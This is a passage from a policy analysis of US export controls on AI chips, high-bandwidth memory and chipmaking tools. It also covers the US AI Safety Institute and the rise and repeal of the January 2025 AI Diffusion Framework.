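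BIS then exempted 33 countries, including Japan, the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, from most of the new requirements. The exemption depends on where the exporter is. ASML can ship a machine from the Netherlands under Dutch rules alone, but a subsidiary shipping the same advanced machine from Malaysia would need an American licence. The licence requirement also removed a reason for American toolmakers to move production to Southeast Asia.

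BIS exempted the 33 countries because they belonged to international export-control groups and had the legal power to control the key equipment, whether or not they actually controlled it. Washington had thus claimed authority over nearly all advanced chipmaking equipment but declined to use it against the Netherlands and Japan, the two countries that mattered most. Both announced further equipment controls in January 2025. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the exemption was part of a bargain.

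South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore, Malaysia and Israel were not on the list. South Korean companies make deposition tools that could replace American ones in Chinese plants. A country outside the 33 can get an exemption for the most advanced equipment by adopting equivalent controls and the same licensing policy. Officials told CSIS they hoped this would persuade Seoul to join the Dutch and Japanese.

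South Korea had reasons to hesitate, since Samsung and SK Hynix had put more than $20 billion into plants in Dalian and Xi'an in 2020 and 2021, and about 60 percent of the country's chip exports went to customers in China in 2022. The government amended its trade law in August 2024 so that it could join controls agreed by a smaller group of countries, but it had not used this power by early 2025. It may have preferred to let the United States impose the restrictions, so that China would have less reason to retaliate against South Korea.

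### High-bandwidth memory

An AI processor calculates much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so without high-bandwidth memory (HBM) it would be idle most of the time. Manufacturers make HBM by stacking memory chips, connecting them with tiny vertical wires and placing the stack next to the processor in the same package. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has estimated that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

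The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted processors but had no countrywide limit on HBM. Huawei could therefore buy it, mostly from Samsung, for its own Ascend AI chips. The December 2024 rule introduced a new measure:

memory bandwidth density = gigabytes per second ÷ area of the stack or its package, in square millimetres

BIS chose density because a limit on each stack's total bandwidth would have let designers use a larger number of smaller stacks.

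Accounts of the threshold differ. CSIS says that the countrywide control starts above 3.3, but the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), puts it at 2. The 3.3 figure is the ceiling for a licence exception:

| Density (GB/s per mm²) | Sale to China |
|---|---|
| 2 or less | Not covered by the HBM control |
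| Above 2 and below 3.3 | Needs a licence unless it meets the exception's conditions |
| 3.3 or more | Needs a licence |

BIS presumes it will deny licenses for sales to Chinese-owned buyers and approve them for sales to foreign companies' operations in China. To use the exception, a seller from the United States or a close partner country must sell directly to the designer of the finished chip and ship directly to the plant that will package it. The finished chip must generally stay below the AI chip thresholds.

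All HBM in production at the time had a bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. A typical stack of HBM2, a generation from 2016, moves about 256 gigabytes per second and covers about 92 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2.8. The figure for HBM3 is around 7. So CSIS was right that HBM2 could still be exported to China under certain conditions, although it gave the wrong threshold for the control.

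The HBM control reaches Samsung and SK Hynix because they use American equipment, and the exemption for 33 countries does not apply to memory. The control does not cover HBM already packaged with a processor. The chip thresholds apply to those products instead, so Nvidia could still sell China the H20 with its HBM3 attached, even though Huawei could not legally buy HBM3 for its own processors.

BIS also tried to stop China from making HBM. It restricted tools that etch the holes for the vertical wires, and it changed its definition of advanced DRAM, the type of memory in an HBM stack. The old definition depended on the spacing of features on the chip, so a manufacturer could fit more memory on a chip by stacking layers without the chip counting as advanced. The new definition uses the size of each memory cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre.

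### SMIC, Huawei and the chips from TSMC

In August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. Chinese state media presented it as proof that the controls had failed. But SMIC had been selling 7-nanometre chips since at least July 2022, before the first rule. Estevez had said the controls would shut down existing production, and the phone showed that they had not.

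Raimondo told a House committee that September that there was no evidence China could make such chips at scale. This was a better argument than her later remark that Huawei's chip was years behind American ones. According to CSIS, SMIC had once expected to produce hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips) a month, but in late 2024 it was producing only in the low tens of thousands. But the restriction on EUV machines probably explains much of the shortfall, and it dates from 2019, before Raimondo took office.

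SMIC also seems to have got around the newer controls. Most tools for making 7-nanometre chips also work for 28-nanometre ones, and analysts at SemiAnalysis accused SMIC of buying tools for the older chips and using them to make the newer ones. Industry sources told CSIS that SMIC, Huawei and others bought American equipment through shell companies. In response, the December 2024 rule added eight warning signs for exporters. One is a plant for older chips that is physically connected to a plant for advanced ones. Sellers must now generally treat the two as a single advanced plant.

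A more damaging discovery came in October 2024, when the research firm TechInsights found components made by Taiwan's TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip. TSMC had officially stopped working for Huawei in 2020. The Wire China reported that Sophgo, a Chinese design company, had ordered chips from TSMC and passed them to Huawei, though Sophgo has denied doing business with it. Government officials later told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million processor dies for the 910B. Part of China's apparent progress in chip manufacturing therefore relied on Taiwanese dies and South Korean memory.

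Commerce ordered TSMC in November 2024 to stop shipping advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025 it issued a rule for foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, and for the companies that package and test them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) described the rule as a set of additional "due diligence procedures". In 2023 BIS had told manufacturers only to investigate suspicious orders. Now they had to presume that any processor made at 16 nanometres or below was a controlled AI chip, so a front company could no longer get AI chips made just by giving a harmless description of them. Manufacturers could overcome the presumption if BIS had approved the designer, or if a trusted manufacturer or packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors.

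### CXMT and the argument over delay

The most surprising omission from the 140 new Entity List entries was ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's strongest DRAM maker and one of only two Chinese companies with a credible path to making advanced HBM. It had reportedly raised its output from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, which made it a very large customer for toolmakers. According to an unconfirmed report in the trade publication DigiTimes Asia, the Japanese government had argued forcefully against listing CXMT.

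BIS did add the other company, XMC, to the list, but gave it a new licence exception for less advanced equipment. Sellers must notify BIS 45 days before shipping and confirm each year that the plant is not making advanced chips. CSIS doubted that this would work, because XMC had public plans for large-scale HBM production and could repurpose the equipment after delivery.

If the report about Japan is true, CXMT illustrates the officials' case for acting with allies. If Washington had acted alone in listing the company, American toolmakers would have lost sales that Japanese toolmakers could have taken, and CXMT would have kept growing. Raimondo described the package as the culmination of a targeted approach "in concert with our allies and partners" and said that no administration had been tougher on China's military modernisation through export controls.

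Critics reply that slow coordination gives China time to stockpile. CXMT reportedly began buying equipment for making HBM in February 2024, shortly after American commentators suggested restricting that equipment. Reuters reported in late July that Washington was likely to restrict HBM too, and Chinese companies were buying huge quantities by early August. The rule came in December, and companies had until the end of that month to comply. CSIS observed that the United States updated its controls about once a year, while Chinese companies responded within weeks.

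The officials' argument is much stronger for equipment than for memory. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that China needs, and Washington wanted their governments to enforce the controls. The machines need parts and servicing for years, so allies can reduce the value of stockpiled machines after the sale. The Dutch government has reportedly declined to renew ASML's licence to service some of its equipment in China. HBM has only three major suppliers, and BIS eventually restricted all of them without a matching South Korean law. BIS could have done so months earlier, and it has no comparable way to reduce the value of memory that China has already bought.

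Coordination has since become harder. BIS has sharply reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments and lost experts who negotiated the earlier deals, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

### Chinese production since the rules

Kessler, Estevez's successor at BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 800,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips for Chinese-linked buyers, although few had been delivered.

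Huawei was also still relying on foreign parts. In October 2025 TechInsights reported finding TSMC dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix in samples of Huawei's newer Ascend 910C. The memory was HBM2E, a generation that did not qualify for the licence exception in the December 2024 rule. This suggests the stockpiles mattered a great deal and Huawei would need new sources of memory when they ran out. In September 2025 Huawei announced that the AI chips it planned for 2026 would use HBM of its own design.

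SMIC has kept improving without EUV. In December 2025, TechInsights examined a Huawei phone processor made with a new SMIC process and found it denser than SMIC's 7-nanometre chips but much less dense than the 5-nanometre chips TSMC has sold since 2020. The same month, Reuters reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that had not yet produced working chips. The Chinese government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would be eleven years after the Dutch restricted exports of ASML's EUV machines.

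## The US AI Safety Institute and the January 2025 AI Diffusion Framework

The rules on chips, memory and equipment covered what developers need to build AI models. From late 2023, Raimondo's department also dealt with the models themselves. It set up the US AI Safety Institute, which tested new models with their developers' consent. A week before she left office, the department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a rule that would have restricted exports of the most powerful models.

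### The AI Safety Institute

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Within days his administration announced that Commerce would create a US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's measurement agency. Raimondo picked its leaders. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* names Elizabeth Kelly as the first director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. In April 2024 Raimondo added Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, as head of AI safety. Congress gave the institute about $10 million for 2024. The BIS budget, which Raimondo thought far too small, was twenty times as large.

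In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda set the terms for the institute's access to the companies' major new models. The institute and its UK counterpart used that access to test Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then OpenAI's o1.

US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers biology, hacking, and software and AI development. The model solved 45 percent of the US institute's hacking challenges, against 35 percent for the best comparison model. On the UK institute's hacking challenges, it did worse than the best comparison model. The institutes published this overview after OpenAI had released o1.

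In November 2024 Raimondo convened the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco, with members from nine countries and the European Union. The American, British and Singaporean institutes had jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1, and the network reported that small differences in method, such as the exact version of the model or the benchmark, could have a large effect on the results. Until the members agree on such details, they cannot safely rely on one another's tests.

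The institute had no legal power over developers, so it could not demand access to a model, delay a release or make a company fix a fault. Biden's order required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic did not depend on the order, so they remained in effect.

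In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that national security had been a cover for censorship and regulation. The testing continued. OpenAI said it had worked with CAISI and the UK institute on safeguards against biological misuse and on the security of its products. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day.

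In April 2026 the administration hired a director for the centre and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now runs the centre as well, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. The centre has also stopped publishing its test results, and in August Congress began asking why. Its budget is still $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Its name has changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

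Two former officials told the AP that a White House office had recently become the centre's informal supervisor. Critics worry that it will soften findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money. Outsiders have little way to judge while the results stay private. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026, but it had not released the text by the following month, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

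### How the Diffusion Framework rationed chips

The Diffusion Framework was binding, and much broader than any of the earlier chip rules. BIS announced it on 13 January 2025. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips to almost any country, and then made exceptions for trusted countries, trusted companies and small orders. As Export Compliance Daily's *US Officials Defend New AI Chip Controls, Say Trump Could Make Changes* (2025) explains, it sorted the world into three groups:

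- **Eighteen allies** could generally buy chips without a licence if the buyer certified that it met certain conditions. Twelve were European: the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. The other six were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand.
- **Arms-embargoed countries**, including China, still faced a presumption of denial. Macau was treated the same way.
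- **Everyone else** needed a licence and had a limit on quantity. This middle group included India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Switzerland.

Each country in the middle group had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. BIS would normally approve licences until a country reached its allocation and refuse them after that. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the allocation equalled about 49,900 H100s, or about 22,000 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its country's allocation.

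The allocation was less of a ceiling than it sounds, because most of the ways to get chips did not count against it:

| Route into a middle-group country | Who could use it | Limit | Counted against the country's allocation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary licence | Any acceptable buyer | 790 million TPP per country (about 49,900 H100s) | Yes |
| Small-order exception | Any acceptable buyer | 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year (about 1,700 H100s) | No |
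| National validated end user | Companies based outside Macau and the arms-embargoed countries | A separate allowance for each company in each country, rising to about 320,000 H100s by early 2027 | No |
| Universal validated end user | Companies based in the United States or the 18 allies | 7 percent of the company's AI computing power in any one country | No |

A validated end user is a company that BIS has cleared in advance, so it does not need a licence for each shipment. National status covered data centres in specified places. Universal status let a company build almost anywhere, but it had to keep at least 75 percent of its AI computing power in the United States and the 18 allies. American companies with this status also had to keep at least 50 percent in the United States.

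An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and at least 750,000 in the United States and allied countries combined. It could put the other 250,000 in the middle group, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four countries to place them all. The 70,000 limit is still larger than a host country's entire allocation.

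The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists the requirements a company had to meet for this freedom in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). They cover ownership, personnel, supply chains and cybersecurity, and include the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud services. Approved companies also had to report to BIS twice a year on where their chips were. BIS set the national allowances so that the largest permitted clusters would be about a year behind the ones it expected developers to use for the most advanced models.

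### The control on model weights

The framework also introduced the first American export control on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can use the model without having the chips needed to train it, so chip controls do little good if the weights leak.

The control applied to closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 operations or more. That threshold was above the 3.8 × 10^25 operations Meta reported for the largest version of Llama 3.1, then one of the biggest open models. BIS would review every licence application with a presumption of denial, because it thought the risks from "even one case of diversion are extreme". But companies based in the United States and the 18 allies could still run their own models in data centres in any country not under an arms embargo. A new foreign direct product rule covered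 weights trained abroad on chips made with American technology.

The small-order limit kept a single buyer well away from the frontier, but the country allocation would not have stopped a determined government from training a model that the rule treated as dangerous. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, a small-order buyer with 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations, while a country that put its whole allocation of 49,900 into one cluster would need about two months.

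BIS exempted models with published weights, whatever their size. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if training them took more than 10^26 operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The second exemption was sensible, since there is little point in guarding a model when anyone can download a better one. But it let foreign developers narrow the control by publishing stronger models, and Chinese companies have since published many. A developer could also escape the control entirely by publishing its model's weights, which would give China access to them more surely than any licensed export.

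### Arguments for and against the framework

The security argument for the framework was that restrictions on China could be no more effective than the restrictions on its neighbours. Smugglers were moving chips through third countries, and Chinese companies could legally rent chips in foreign data centres. Sullivan said the framework would make it "hard" to use either method. The reporting requirements would also have let BIS learn where many of the world's AI chips were.

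Sullivan also wanted to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries, rather than let it move offshore as chip and battery production had. This aim explains the 50 percent rule for American companies better than concern about smuggling does, because a data centre in Germany is hardly more likely to lose its chips to China than one in Texas.

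Nvidia called the framework "unprecedented and misguided" and complained that officials had drafted it in secret. The Semiconductor Industry Association said it would cede strategic markets to competitors. That argument depends on a competitor having chips to sell. BIS later gave Congress an estimate that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Chinese buyers wanted far more than that, so Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia in dozens of countries at once. The worry is more reasonable over five or ten years, because a government that cannot count on American supply has a reason to help build an alternative.

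Microsoft's objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest, since the company was well placed to become a universal validated end user. In February 2025 it asked the Trump administration to drop the quantity limits but keep the security standards. Anthropic, which develops AI models but does not sell chips, supported the framework but wanted a lower limit on small orders because smugglers could exploit such orders. I think Anthropic was right about this weakness. The limit applied to each recipient, so a smuggler with ten front companies might have obtained 17,000 H100s a year without a licence.

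The framework also offended governments that considered themselves close to Washington. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members were not among the 18 allies, and the European Commission protested that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. The split was also awkward in practice because the EU is a single market, and a cloud company in Germany, which was among the 18, may well want a data centre in Poland, which was not.

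Industry groups were also angry about the timing. BIS gave the public 120 days to comment and companies 120 days to comply, so companies would have had to start obeying the rule on 15 May 2025, the day comments closed, before BIS could change anything in response. An official said that American models were only six to 18 months ahead of Chinese ones and that waiting longer to publish would have led to stockpiling, but buyers still had four months to stockpile before compliance began.

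Raimondo defended the rule modestly, telling reporters that her department had "taken pains" to consult industry and lawmakers but that "this is very hard, and no rule is perfect". She hoped the Trump administration would make full use of the comment period and said she expected it to make changes. In her official statement she emphasised sharing AI with partner countries as much as keeping it from adversaries, and she left most of the strategic argument to Sullivan. He said that agencies had worked on the rule for eight months, which makes it hard to see why it had to come out in the administration's last week.

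### Rescission and replacement

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, Commerce announced that it would rescind the framework and told its staff not to enforce it. The department called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler rule, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* recounts. Commerce also objected that the framework gave dozens of countries second-class status. Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, and Nvidia announced a large sale of AI chips to a Saudi state-backed company.

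The announcement of the rescission did not repeal the framework, which remained in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

Senator Elizabeth Warren had meanwhile asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, whether Commerce had followed the law requiring agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. Commerce argued that it had only begun a process and told the public how it would use its discretion. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) agreed that the planned rescission was not yet final, but concluded that the blanket refusal to enforce the framework was itself a rule that Congress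 should have received. Commerce had weakened its case by saying that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace".

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally repealed the framework on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that nobody had ever enforced the framework. The repeal removed the worldwide licence requirement, the accompanying country allocations and the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept an exception for shipping chips to be manufactured or stored, as well as the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

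The 2026 rule deals with Chinese companies renting computing power more directly than the framework did. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The framework mostly limited how many chips a country could have, while the 2026 rule limits how much computing power a data centre can supply to Chinese companies without a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts to users.

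The change greatly relaxes the rules for most of the former middle group. A Polish company can now buy as many H100s as it likes for European customers, but its supplier needs a licence if the supplier knows that the company will rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese firm. The new rule names five countries that require licences, including Singapore and Brazil, but even they have no fixed allocation. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries to that list after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.
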